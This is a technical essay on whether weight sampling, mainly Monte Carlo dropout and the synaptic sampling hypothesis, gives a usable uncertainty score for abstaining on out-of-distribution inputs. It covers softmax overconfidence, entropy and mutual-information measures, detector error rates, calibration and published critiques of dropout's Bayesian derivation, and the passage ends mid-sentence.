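# Weight sampling as an abstention signal: synaptic sampling, Monte Carlo dropout and out-of-distribution inputs

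## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Weight sampling estimates how uncertain a neural network's answer is. A neural network computes its answer through many connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight, set by training. In weight sampling, the weights vary at random from run to run, so a single input yields a spread of answers, and the size of the spread serves as a measure of uncertainty. Some neuroscientists suspect that unreliable synapses, the connections between nerve cells, do something similar in the brain. This hypothesis is called synaptic sampling. In machine learning, a well-known version of weight sampling is Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on every run. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gave a statistical justification for it. Both lines of work suggest withholding the answer when the spread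 is large. This rule matters most for inputs unlike those in the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

On October 20, 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised a gun alert over a student holding a bag of crisps. The software, made by Omnilert, searches school camera footage for objects that resemble firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, cites a lawsuit that the student and three friends filed in November 2026, which alleges that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent. Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the student's hand movements together with the object's position and reflective surface.

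A firearm detector needs no category for snack packets, so its output could only place the scene somewhere between gun and no gun. Whether the image was OOD in the strict sense depends on Omnilert's training pictures, and this may have been an ordinary mistake on a familiar kind of scene. Research datasets offer clearer cases. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 2,000 photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled images. One example is verdigris, the green film on weathered copper. They kept only pictures that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, labelled wrongly with high confidence, so the collection shows that such inputs exist but not how common they are. The pictures also misled classifiers that were not used in the selection.

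The confidence figure comes from the last step of the computation. For each class k the network produces a raw score z_k, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

P(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs only over the classes in the training set. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves P(k) unchanged, so the output depends only on the differences between logits, which can be large even when the input fits every class badly. For example, a classifier might separate cats from dogs by one measured feature x, with a dog logit that exceeds the cat logit by 2x. At x = 1, inside the range of the training animals, the probability of dog is 0.88. At x = 10, far outside that range, it is within a few billionths of 1.

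Larger networks have the same defect. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region. There the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the factor, so the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes share the same linear part in a region. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards neural networks that provably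 know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) later presented a method that guarantees low confidence far from the training data.

The problem also appears in experiments with inputs inside the pixel limits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91 percent. Softmax confidence was still informative, since a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90 percent of the time. A confidence of 91 percent is therefore not evidence of familiarity on its own, but its rank among the confidences of real digits is some evidence. The ranking becomes less reliable as the unfamiliar inputs get closer to the training data. When a part-of-speech tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal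 was run on weblogs, the familiar input received the higher confidence in only 61 percent of such comparisons. Researchers therefore distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which do not.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the trouble comes from confusing uncertainty about which known label fits an input with uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. A blurred photograph of a pet can be familiar but hard to label, while a network trained on dogs and cats can confidently mislabel an airplane whose features happen to separate the two classes. They also distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class absent from training, from covariate shift, where the class is known but its appearance has changed, as when typed characters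 replace handwritten ones. Abstaining under semantic shift loses no correct answers because every available label is wrong, but under covariate shift the network may still be right, so abstaining can discard a correct answer.

Abstention means withholding an answer, usually to pass the input to a person or a fallback system. Hein and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who checks a diagnosis and a second set of sensors in a car. Gal and Ghahramani mention a post office that sorts letters by zip code and sends the doubtful ones to a clerk. The benefit of abstaining depends on what happens after the hand-over. The Banner reported that at Kenwood, reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but the principal, unaware of the cancellation, raised the alarm eleven minutes later and police came. According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's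 Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), officers with drawn guns handcuffed all four boys.

### Averaging over weights

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well, and they can give quite different answers elsewhere. The Bayesian approach keeps these alternatives in play. It begins with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over weight settings w chosen before any data arrive, and the training data D turn the prior into the posterior over weights:

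p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Settings that make the observed labels likely gain probability, and settings that make them unlikely lose it. The prediction for a new input x is then an average over all settings, in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. The usual approximation is to draw T weight settings, run the network once with each, and average the T softmax outputs. Each run is called a stochastic pass. Drawing from the true posterior is also infeasible, so practical methods draw from a substitute distribution. MC dropout uses the one produced by randomly switching off units. A deep ensemble instead trains several networks separately from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as the score.

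The cat-and-dog classifier shows why averaging might help. Suppose it has a second feature, brightness, which was zero in every training picture. The training data then tell us nothing about the weight on brightness, so if the prior treats the two weights independently, that weight keeps its prior distribution and is as likely to be negative as positive. For a new picture with a brightness of 10, some weight samples strongly favor cat and others dog, so the average is near one half. But if the new picture is unusual only because x = 10, and the training data have fixed the weight on x as clearly positive, every sample classifies it as a dog. Whether the samples disagree depends on which features make the input unusual and on which weights the training data left uncertain.

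### Measuring the spread

An average near one half can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, as in the toss of a fair coin, and more data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the right model, which more data can reduce. For example, a coin with either two heads or two tails is unpredictable only until someone looks at it. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods. They describe OOD detection as a common test of epistemic scores, because an input from a never-seen distribution is the prototypical case of epistemic uncertainty.

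Three formulas turn the passes into scores. In them, p_t(k) is the probability of class k on pass t, and m(k) is its average over the T passes. The entropy of a distribution p, in bits, is H(p) = −Σ_k p(k) log₂ p(k). It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely.

Predictive entropy = H(m)

Mutual information = H(m) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

Predictive variance of class k = (1/T) Σ_t (p_t(k) − m(k))²

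Predictive entropy mixes both kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes, leaving only the disagreement between passes. Predictive variance also measures disagreement, but uses squared distance instead of entropy. The following table applies all three measures to a two-class problem with four passes.

| Output of the four passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single passes | Mutual information | Predictive variance |
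|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| (1, 0) twice, (0, 1) twice | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.1) twice, (0.1, 0.9) twice | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.16 |
| (0.99, 0.01) every time | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Four passes of (0.5, 0.5) correspond to the fair coin, and an even split between (1, 0) and (0, 1) corresponds to the trick coin. Both cases have the same averaged prediction, with an entropy of 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0 bits for the fair coin and 1 bit for the trick coin. The bottom row matters for safety because if the input is a crisp bag and all four passes put the probability of a gun at 0.99, every score is close to zero and the rule accepts the wrong answer.

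The best score depends on the purpose. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that mutual information worked best for detecting OOD inputs. For avoiding errors on the ordinary test set, a measure of total uncertainty worked best if it matched the loss used to count the errors. Mutual information should be called "epistemic" only if the passes are draws from a posterior, because adding noise to the weights can raise it even when the training data support the same conclusions as before.

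### Errors of a detector

A detector flags an input if its score is above a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate and usually raises the miss rate. To compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

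Suppose four familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.7. If each familiar input is paired with each OOD input, the OOD input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A threshold of 0.4 catches both OOD inputs but also flags one of the four familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 25 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm but misses one of the OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard score, based on how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

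The share of a detector's flags that are false depends on how rare OOD inputs are, so it can't be worked out from the AUROC or the false-alarm rate alone. With 10,000 familiar inputs, 10 OOD inputs, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent, a detector raises 100 false alarms and 8 correct ones, so about 93 percent of its flags are false. People often confuse this share with the false-alarm rate in public debate. The Kenwood lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the schools required a call to the police, and some of the rest involved replica weapons. Both numbers are shares of alerts, so neither gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless scenes that set off an alert.

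### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on uncertainty use the word "calibrated" for at least three properties, and a method can have one without the others.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are correct, so it correctly labels 80 percent of the inputs to which it gives a top probability of 0.8. Researchers normally check this on data similar to the training data. If an input belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on, every label is wrong and any confidence above zero is too high.

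A score is calibrated when its values correspond to known error rates. Mutual information is not a probability, but it can be calibrated with labelled test data. For example, if the model gets 12 percent of the test inputs scoring near 0.3 bits wrong, a score of 0.3 bits corresponds to a 12 percent error rate. This mapping holds for inputs with the same mix of cases as the test data. If hard or unfamiliar cases become more common, the error rate at 0.3 bits can be much higher.

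A calibrated threshold is set to produce a chosen false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5 percent, one can sort 1,000 familiar inputs that were not used in training by score and place the threshold just below the 50th highest. About 5 percent of future inputs from the same source should then score above it. This procedure is attractive because it needs no OOD examples, but without them it cannot guarantee any particular miss rate. If the scores were random numbers, the threshold would still flag about 5 percent of familiar inputs, but it would also flag only about 5 percent of OOD inputs and miss the other 95 percent. An abstention rule therefore needs both a calibrated threshold and a score that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

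### The argument in four premises

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether uncertainty about the weights is what is missing. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) argues that it is, and mainly attributes the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues proved to the lack of such uncertainty. Li and colleagues list Bayesian methods and ensembles among the remedies that fail, because these methods still estimate label uncertainty, even if they estimate it better. The dispute concerns the second of the four premises below. The rule might still work if the first premise is false, since a deep ensemble can give a useful score without any claim to sample a posterior exactly, but the rule would then need support from measurement instead of theory. If the third or fourth premise is false, a user has a score that may rank inputs well but no assurance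 about the errors that follow from acting on it.

1. The noise samples the posterior. The random variation in the weights, whether from dropout or from unreliable synapses, draws weight settings roughly as often as the training data and a reasonable prior warrant.
2. Posterior samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Weight settings that agree on familiar inputs give clearly different answers on OOD inputs, near as well as far.
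3. A threshold on the disagreement can deliver a promised false-alarm rate, at a miss rate low enough to make abstention worthwhile.
4. The calibration holds in use. The promised rates survive when cameras, hospitals or populations change, and when someone chooses inputs in order to defeat the detector.

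## Monte Carlo dropout: its derivation and what its variance measures

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to memorize its training examples. On every training pass, it sets randomly chosen units to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The probability that a unit is kept is the keep probability p, and the dropout rate is 1 − p. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and multiply the weights by p to compensate, but MC dropout leaves it on. Gal and Ghahramani stress that this requires no change to how people already train networks. If their argument holds, any network trained with dropout before every layer of weights already satisfies the first premise, at least approximately.

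### Dropout training as approximate inference

The derivation begins by moving the randomness from the units to the weights. Dropping a unit has the same effect as deleting every weight that carries its output to the next layer. If M is the matrix of trained weights for a layer, a stochastic pass therefore uses

W = M · diag(z), where each z_j is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

Here diag(z) is a diagonal matrix of the random zeros and ones, so each z_j either keeps a column of M or sets it to zero. The random masks make W random, and q(w) is its distribution. Training can change M but not the form of q.

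Gal and Ghahramani then treat q as a substitute for the posterior and look for the M that brings the two closest together. This is variational inference: choosing, from a family of simple distributions, the one nearest to a distribution that nobody can compute. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log[q(w) / p(w)] dw, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The posterior itself is unknown, but by Bayes' rule the divergence from it differs only by a constant from

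− ∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

The first term is small when the sampled weights fit the data, and the second is small when q stays close to the prior.

A training program has to be able to compute both terms. The first is a sum over the N training examples, and a single random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of it. In regression with Gaussian noise of precision τ (one divided by the noise variance), each example contributes (τ/2)(y_n − ŷ_n)² plus a constant, where ŷ_n is the network's output under that mask. For the second term, Gal and Ghahramani give each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. They approximate the divergence by (p l²/2)‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Dividing everything by τN and leaving out the bias terms gives

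(1/N) Σ_n ½(y_n − ŷ_n)² + (p l² / 2τN) ‖M‖².

This variational objective is the ordinary squared-error loss under dropout plus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. The two objectives coincide when the weight decay strength λ equals p l² / (2τN). Training with dropout and weight decay is then variational inference. The derivation extends to classification, with the softmax loss in place of squared error and τ set to 1.

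The published result concerns Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. In a Gaussian process, the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a covariance function determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. Gal and Ghahramani start from a covariance function that averages over infinitely many random hidden units, then average over only K units instead, which yields a network with K hidden units. In their appendix, they add that the result can also be read as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, which is the reading relevant to the first premise.

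If μ is the average output of T stochastic passes, the predictive variance is

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ_t (ŷ_t − μ)², with τ = p l² / (2Nλ).

For example, p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001 give τ = 4.5, so the first term is about 0.22. This term represents noise in the outcome and is the same for every input, so it cannot help separate familiar inputs from OOD ones. An abstention rule has to rely on the second term, the spread of the outputs across passes.

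The constant term also complicates the paper's main numerical result. On ten regression datasets, dropout had a higher average log-likelihood, the log probability given to the true answers, than two earlier Bayesian methods. But Gal and Ghahramani chose the τ that worked best on validation data. On the Boston Housing dataset, dropout scored −2.46 and an older variational method scored −2.90. Setting the dropout rate to zero, which removes the spread, still gave −2.59, so about 70 percent of the improvement over the older method remained without any variation between passes. Since the test data came from the same source as the training data, these scores are weak evidence that the spread increases with unfamiliarity.

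### The objection about point masses

The weakest step of the derivation is the divergence from the prior. Dropout's q puts all its probability on a finite number of weight settings, but a Gaussian prior gives any finite set of settings zero probability. The exact divergence is therefore infinite for every M, so there is nothing to minimize. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. They acknowledge that the divergence tends to infinity as the width shrinks to zero, but argue that when the width is at the limit of a computer's precision, the term responsible is just a large constant. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) examines this flaw and describes another repair, which Gal proposed in 2016 and which restricts both the prior and q to the same finite grid of values. According to the paper, the two repairs lead to the same optimization problem.

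The match with dropout training can thus be restored, but the discarded constant contains the entropy of q, a measure of how widely q spreads its probability. In variational inference with a more flexible q, this term favors a broad distribution over any weight that the data leave undetermined. In dropout with a fixed rate, training cannot change the term, and the prior's only remaining effect is to pull each weight towards zero.

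Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested the approximation against an exact posterior. Their true curve was a weighted sum of ten fixed bump-shaped functions, and they fitted a model of the same form, so the posterior has a formula. Ten weights allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dropout masks, each giving one curve. None of these was the true curve, so MC dropout gave the true model zero probability. The divergence of dropout's distribution from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for Gaussian approximations.

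On its own, this test is too strict. Any finite collection of weight settings would fail it, including a deep ensemble or 1,024 draws from the exact posterior, because a draw from a continuous distribution practically never matches the true weights exactly. In the same comparison, an ordinary network fit with one setting of the weights also got a probability of zero and an infinite divergence. Still, more draws from the exact posterior would come ever closer to the true weights, while more dropout passes would only repeat the same 1,024 curves. But a network with thousands of units has so many masks that their finite number hardly matters.

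The choice of distance is also disputable. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, lists several reasonable ways to measure how far an approximation is from the true posterior, and sees no reason to regard any of them as the correct one. An approximation that is best by one measure can be poor by another. He recommends judging an approximation by how useful it is for the decision at hand. For abstention, what matters is where the passes disagree, not whether one of them is exactly right.

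Le Folgoc and colleagues have a stronger objection, which the reply about discrete approximations does not answer. All 1,024 points come from setting entries of one weight vector to zero. The distribution therefore has many separate peaks even when the exact posterior has only one, and the distances between the peaks reflect the size of the weights rather than uncertainty about them. Training changes the vector but not the distribution of the masks. The paper concludes that dropout amounts to a single best estimate of the weights, combined with a prior assumption that many weights are zero.

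### What the spread depends on

A single linear unit makes the difficulty concrete. Its output under dropout is ŷ = Σ_i m_i z_i x_i, where the m_i are trained weights and the x_i are inputs. Each z_i has variance p(1 − p) and the masks are independent, so

Var(ŷ) = p(1 − p) Σ_i m_i² x_i².

In this formula, the training data affect the spread only through the weights. The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the distance to the nearest one.

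Suppose such a unit has two inputs and a keep probability of 0.9. Every training example has x = (1, 0), and the true weight on the first input is 2. Minimizing the expected squared error with slight weight decay gives a first weight m_1 very close to 2. The second input is always zero in training, so the squared error does not depend on m_2, and weight decay eventually shrinks m_2 to zero. The dropout variance is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36 at the familiar input (1, 0) and 0 at the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

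Exact Bayesian regression does the opposite. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 1, the first weight's posterior variance after n examples is 1/(1 + n), while the second weight's stays at 1. The table below compares the two methods, leaving out the noise in the outcome itself.

| Input | Dropout variance | Exact variance, 100 examples | Exact variance, 10,000 examples |
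|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training input | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| (0, 1), a direction absent from training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.36 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| (10, 0) | 36 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A threshold low enough to flag (0, 1) would also flag every familiar input. In the cat-and-dog example, dropout with weight decay would likewise shrink the weight on brightness to zero, so an unusual brightness would not affect the output of any pass. Without weight decay, the weight would stay at its random starting value, and the spread would depend on that value.

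Dropout gives a large spread at (10, 0) because the input is large in a direction with a large weight. Only some OOD inputs have this property.

Larger networks have a mechanism that the single unit lacks. The expected squared error under dropout splits into two parts:

E(y − ŷ)² = (y − E ŷ)² + Var(ŷ).

Training therefore penalizes spread at the training inputs, and a network with spare units can reduce it by dividing the computation among them. If 100 identical inputs replace the single one above, the best weight for each is 2/(0.1 + 0.9 × 100), or about 0.022, and the variance at the training input falls from 0.36 to about 0.004. The loss does not directly penalize spread at other inputs, so it can be larger there, which is a good reason to expect dropout to work as an OOD score in some networks even if its Bayesian justification fails. But the loss does not reward spread at unfamiliar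 inputs either, so whether it is large there depends on the network's internal features.

### Carbon dioxide and the choice of nonlinearity

Those features help in Gal and Ghahramani's best-known demonstration. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then tested predictions well beyond the training period. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units each, with dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. With dropout turned off at prediction time, a ReLU network predicted zero, on the normalized scale, at a point far from the data, with no sign of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the average prediction there was still wrong, but the predictions from individual passes varied widely. A Gaussian process with a standard covariance function behaved similarly.

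The result depended on the nonlinearity. In the ReLU network the spread kept growing with distance from the data. In a network of tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1, it stayed bounded, and Gal and Ghahramani had to magnify it to make it visible in their plot. They explain that the two nonlinearities correspond to different covariance functions. The formula for the linear unit gives a more direct account if one applies it to the last layer, with the outputs of the hidden units, h_i(x), in place of the inputs:

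Var(ŷ) = p(1 − p) Σ_i m_i² h_i(x)².

This is the part of the variance that comes from the last set of masks when the hidden outputs are fixed. ReLU outputs can grow without limit as an input moves away from the data, and this variance grows with them. Tanh outputs level off, so the sum cannot exceed p(1 − p) Σ_i m_i². Replacing ReLU with tanh therefore changes how the score behaves far from the data, even when the data are the same.

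A second demonstration used a classifier of handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. Gal and Ghahramani gave it twelve images of a 1, each rotated further than the one before. The network labelled the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images in the middle, the softmax outputs of 100 passes were scattered across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A rule that abstains when the spread is large would have withheld the wrong answer 5, but a single rotated digit cannot show how often the rule works.

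Their appendix also states that the dropout model "is not calibrated". The size of the spread depends on the covariance function and the scale of the data, so spreads from different models can't be compared directly. A standard deviation of 5 is high if almost all other inputs have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15. The proposed remedy is to convert each spread into a percentile among the spreads on the training data. This puts different models on a common scale but doesn't change the order of the inputs within each model. In the two-input example, (0, 1) would still rank below every familiar input.

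### A gap in the training data

The carbon dioxide test used inputs outside the range of the training data. Inputs can also be unfamiliar because they lie in a gap between training examples, and dropout has done worse on these. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2026), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted wavy curves of a single input between −1.3 and 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 15, 50 or 150 training points and two levels of noise. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they drew with the No-U-Turn Sampler, an algorithm whose draws approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

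The Gaussian process and the sampled network both gave narrow intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap. The dropout intervals had roughly the same width everywhere, whatever the number of training points. When Djupskås and colleagues repeated the experiment from four random starts, the average curves differed, but the variance was flat each time. In a test with two inputs, the training data surrounded an empty disc. The dropout network made large errors inside the disc, but its variance stayed constant across the whole area. The dropout network had 10,000 training examples and the Gaussian process had 500.

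The last-layer formula probably explains part of the conflict with the carbon dioxide result. ReLU outputs tend to increase with an input's distance from the origin, which can differ from its distance from the data. Inputs far beyond the data therefore tend to produce large outputs, but inputs in a gap centered on zero do not. Djupskås and colleagues note that the dropout variance was sometimes lower in regions without data than in regions with data.

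Combining the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starts widened the intervals where data were missing and made them look more like those of the two Bayesian methods. The intervals looked even more similar when the networks were trained without dropout. The useful disagreement between predictions therefore came mainly from the separate training runs, as in a deep ensemble, and each additional network requires more computation.

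These experiments are small, and the comparison is not perfectly matched, since the sampled network used tanh units and the dropout network used ReLU. The dropout networks also fitted rather poorly, with a mean squared error that averaged 0.38 over 100 random starts on standardized data. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method altogether would take further experiments, but they have established that a flat spread is possible on an easy problem where the right answer is known.

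Two earlier papers report similar trouble on simple regression tasks. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), networks trained on 50 random resamplings of the data gave useful uncertainty estimates, but the researchers could not get effective estimates from dropout. *NOMU* (2021), which proposes a competing method, gives an example in which the standard deviation from dropout was more than 100 times that of the noise at every training point. A posterior should be no wider than about the noise level at a point whose value has been observed. The paper attributes the excess to a failure to approximate the posterior rather than to an unsuitable prior. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, describes the dropout passes as samples from an approximate posterior but warns that the method can go wrong far from the training data.

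### More data, the same spread

The two-input example has a second problem besides the missing spread at (0, 1). The variance at the familiar input is 0.36 whether the unit has seen 100 examples or 10,000, so it cannot be measuring epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink with more data.

Ian Osband made this argument in 2016, and *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) corrected and extended his calculation. In a simple one-layer network trained with squared error, the variance depends on the dropout rate and the number of units, but not on the amount of data or its scatter. It is also proportional to the square of the average target value. In a model of this kind without a separate bias term, converting temperatures around 20 °C to kelvin would make the variance over 200 times as large, because the average would rise from 20 to 293.

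*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which Osband co-wrote, generalizes the point to any architecture and loss function. It includes a lemma that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Duplication does not change the average loss, so training arrives at the same weights, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance. A Bayesian model that treated the copies as new observations would become more certain. The paper describes the lemma as "somewhat contrived", since real data do not arrive as exact copies. Under Gal and Ghahramani's formula, the weight decay should also become weaker as N grows, so the weights would change a little. But they would settle at fixed values, and so would the spread, instead of falling to zero.

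The objection matters in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and should explore less as it learns more. Gal and Ghahramani had tried dropout for this. Their program ran a single stochastic pass before each move and took the action that looked best on that pass, so uncertainty led to exploration. After an initial period of random moves, it needed 25 batches of training to reach a reward that a standard method reached after 175. But it seemed to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to the random moves it was still making. One would expect this from a spread that persists as data accumulate.

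The main reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data, as *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does. Gradient descent cannot directly adjust the probability of a mask that is either 0 or 1, so the method replaces it with a mask that varies smoothly between the two. When the rate can change, the entropy of the masks is no longer constant, and the penalty from the prior becomes

(p l²/2) ‖M‖² − K H(p),

where K is the number of units that the mask covers and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The entropy H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this term favors a dropout rate of one half. The fit to the data favors a lower rate and gains weight with every new example. *Deep Learning in Wide-field Surveys* (2019), a paper on finding gravitational lenses, describes the consequence: large models trained on little data have rates near 0.5, and the rate falls for models of any size as data accumulate. In the experiments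 of *Concrete Dropout*, the learned rates performed as well as hand-tuned ones on standard regression datasets and handwritten digits, and the uncertainty of a reinforcement-learning program fell as it gathered data.

This answers Osband's objection in its original form, because the spread now depends on the amount of data, but the spread can still be wrong. In the two-input example with 100 training examples, minimizing the new objective gives a dropout rate below 10⁻⁴⁰, so the variance at the familiar input is practically zero, whereas the exact value is 0.01. With 100 identical inputs in place of the first one, the best rate would be about 0.48, so how quickly the spread shrinks depends heavily on how many units carry the same signal. Learning the rate also doesn't create spread in directions that the data never covered. At (0, 1) the variance remains zero at any dropout rate, because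 the weight that would have to vary is zero.

### Choosing the dropout rate

Most users still set the dropout rate by hand. Gal and Ghahramani had some evidence that the choice matters little. In the carbon dioxide test, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different spreads at the start of training, but the spreads were almost indistinguishable by the end. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that both networks were converging to the same Gaussian process.

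Later work on image classifiers found much greater sensitivity to the dropout rate. Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) compared dropout with their own variational method in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*. A rate of 0.1 worked best for every architecture they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In one small network, a rate of 0.01 led to overfitting, with accuracy 10.3 percentage points higher on the training images than on new ones. At a rate of 0.2, accuracy was 7.7 points lower on the training images than on new ones. On ImageNet even 0.1 performed badly, so they used 0.05.

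The dropout rate also affects calibration. Osawa and colleagues measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For ResNet-18, a widely used image network, trained on CIFAR-10, this gap was 0.166 with dropout and 0.082 with ordinary training. With dropout, the classifier was underconfident, and its predictions had high entropy even on familiar images. On ImageNet, the same architecture had a gap of only 0.012 with dropout, the best of the seven methods they compared, but they attribute this to an "excessively tuned" dropout rate. Good calibration with dropout may therefore come from tuning the rate on labelled data from the familiar distribution, which gives no information about OOD inputs.

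For abstention, the ranking of inputs by variance matters more than the average variance, because a recalibrated threshold can correct for a dropout rate that doubles every variance. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) found that the scores of two independently trained models agreed less the more their dropout rates differed, and that the rate with the best agreement varied from one dataset to another. Changing the rate can therefore change which inputs a system abstains on, as well as how many.

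*Rate-In* (2024) proposes adjusting the dropout rates while the network is in use, according to how much information each layer loses through dropout. On synthetic regression data, its intervals were narrower and more stable under increasing noise than those from a constant rate of 0.10, and the final rates did not depend on the initial ones. The user must still decide how much information loss to accept, though this may be easier than choosing a dropout rate.

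Careful tuning can make dropout the best practical option for a particular task. In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026) developed a classifier for a telescope survey that may collect 40 million spectra in five years. They searched over settings, found a clear peak in accuracy at dropout rates between 8 and 18 percent, and chose 12.5 percent. MC dropout raised accuracy from 91.5 to 92.6 percent on real spectra and from 92.8 to 93.9 percent on simulated ones. It also gave well-calibrated probabilities with little extra computation, while the other probabilistic methods they tried confused classes more often. All the spectra in these tests belonged to the classes used in training, so the search could not favor a rate that makes passes disagree on an unknown kind of object.

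## Synaptic sampling in brains and in noisy chips

Biological synapses are unreliable. When a nerve cell fires a spike, the voltage of the receiving cell changes briefly. The size of this change, the postsynaptic potential (PSP), varies greatly from spike to spike. Often the synapse releases no transmitter and the spike has no effect. The synaptic sampling hypothesis holds that this variability is useful because the varying strengths are draws from a posterior over weights, though neuroscientists have mostly treated it as noise that corrupts the signal. If the hypothesis is right, the variability would reflect how tightly the data constrain each weight, unlike the noise in MC dropout.

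"Synaptic sampling" refers to two theories, one in which weights drift over hours or days and another in which a synapse draws a new weight at every spike.

### Weights that drift

Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues (2015), in *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference*, start from the observation that synapses never settle down. The spines on which many synapses sit keep changing in volume even without synaptic activity, and a significant share of the contact points in adult visual cortex appear or disappear within a week. Most models of learning move the weights towards one best setting. Kappel and colleagues instead let every synaptic parameter θ_i wander according to

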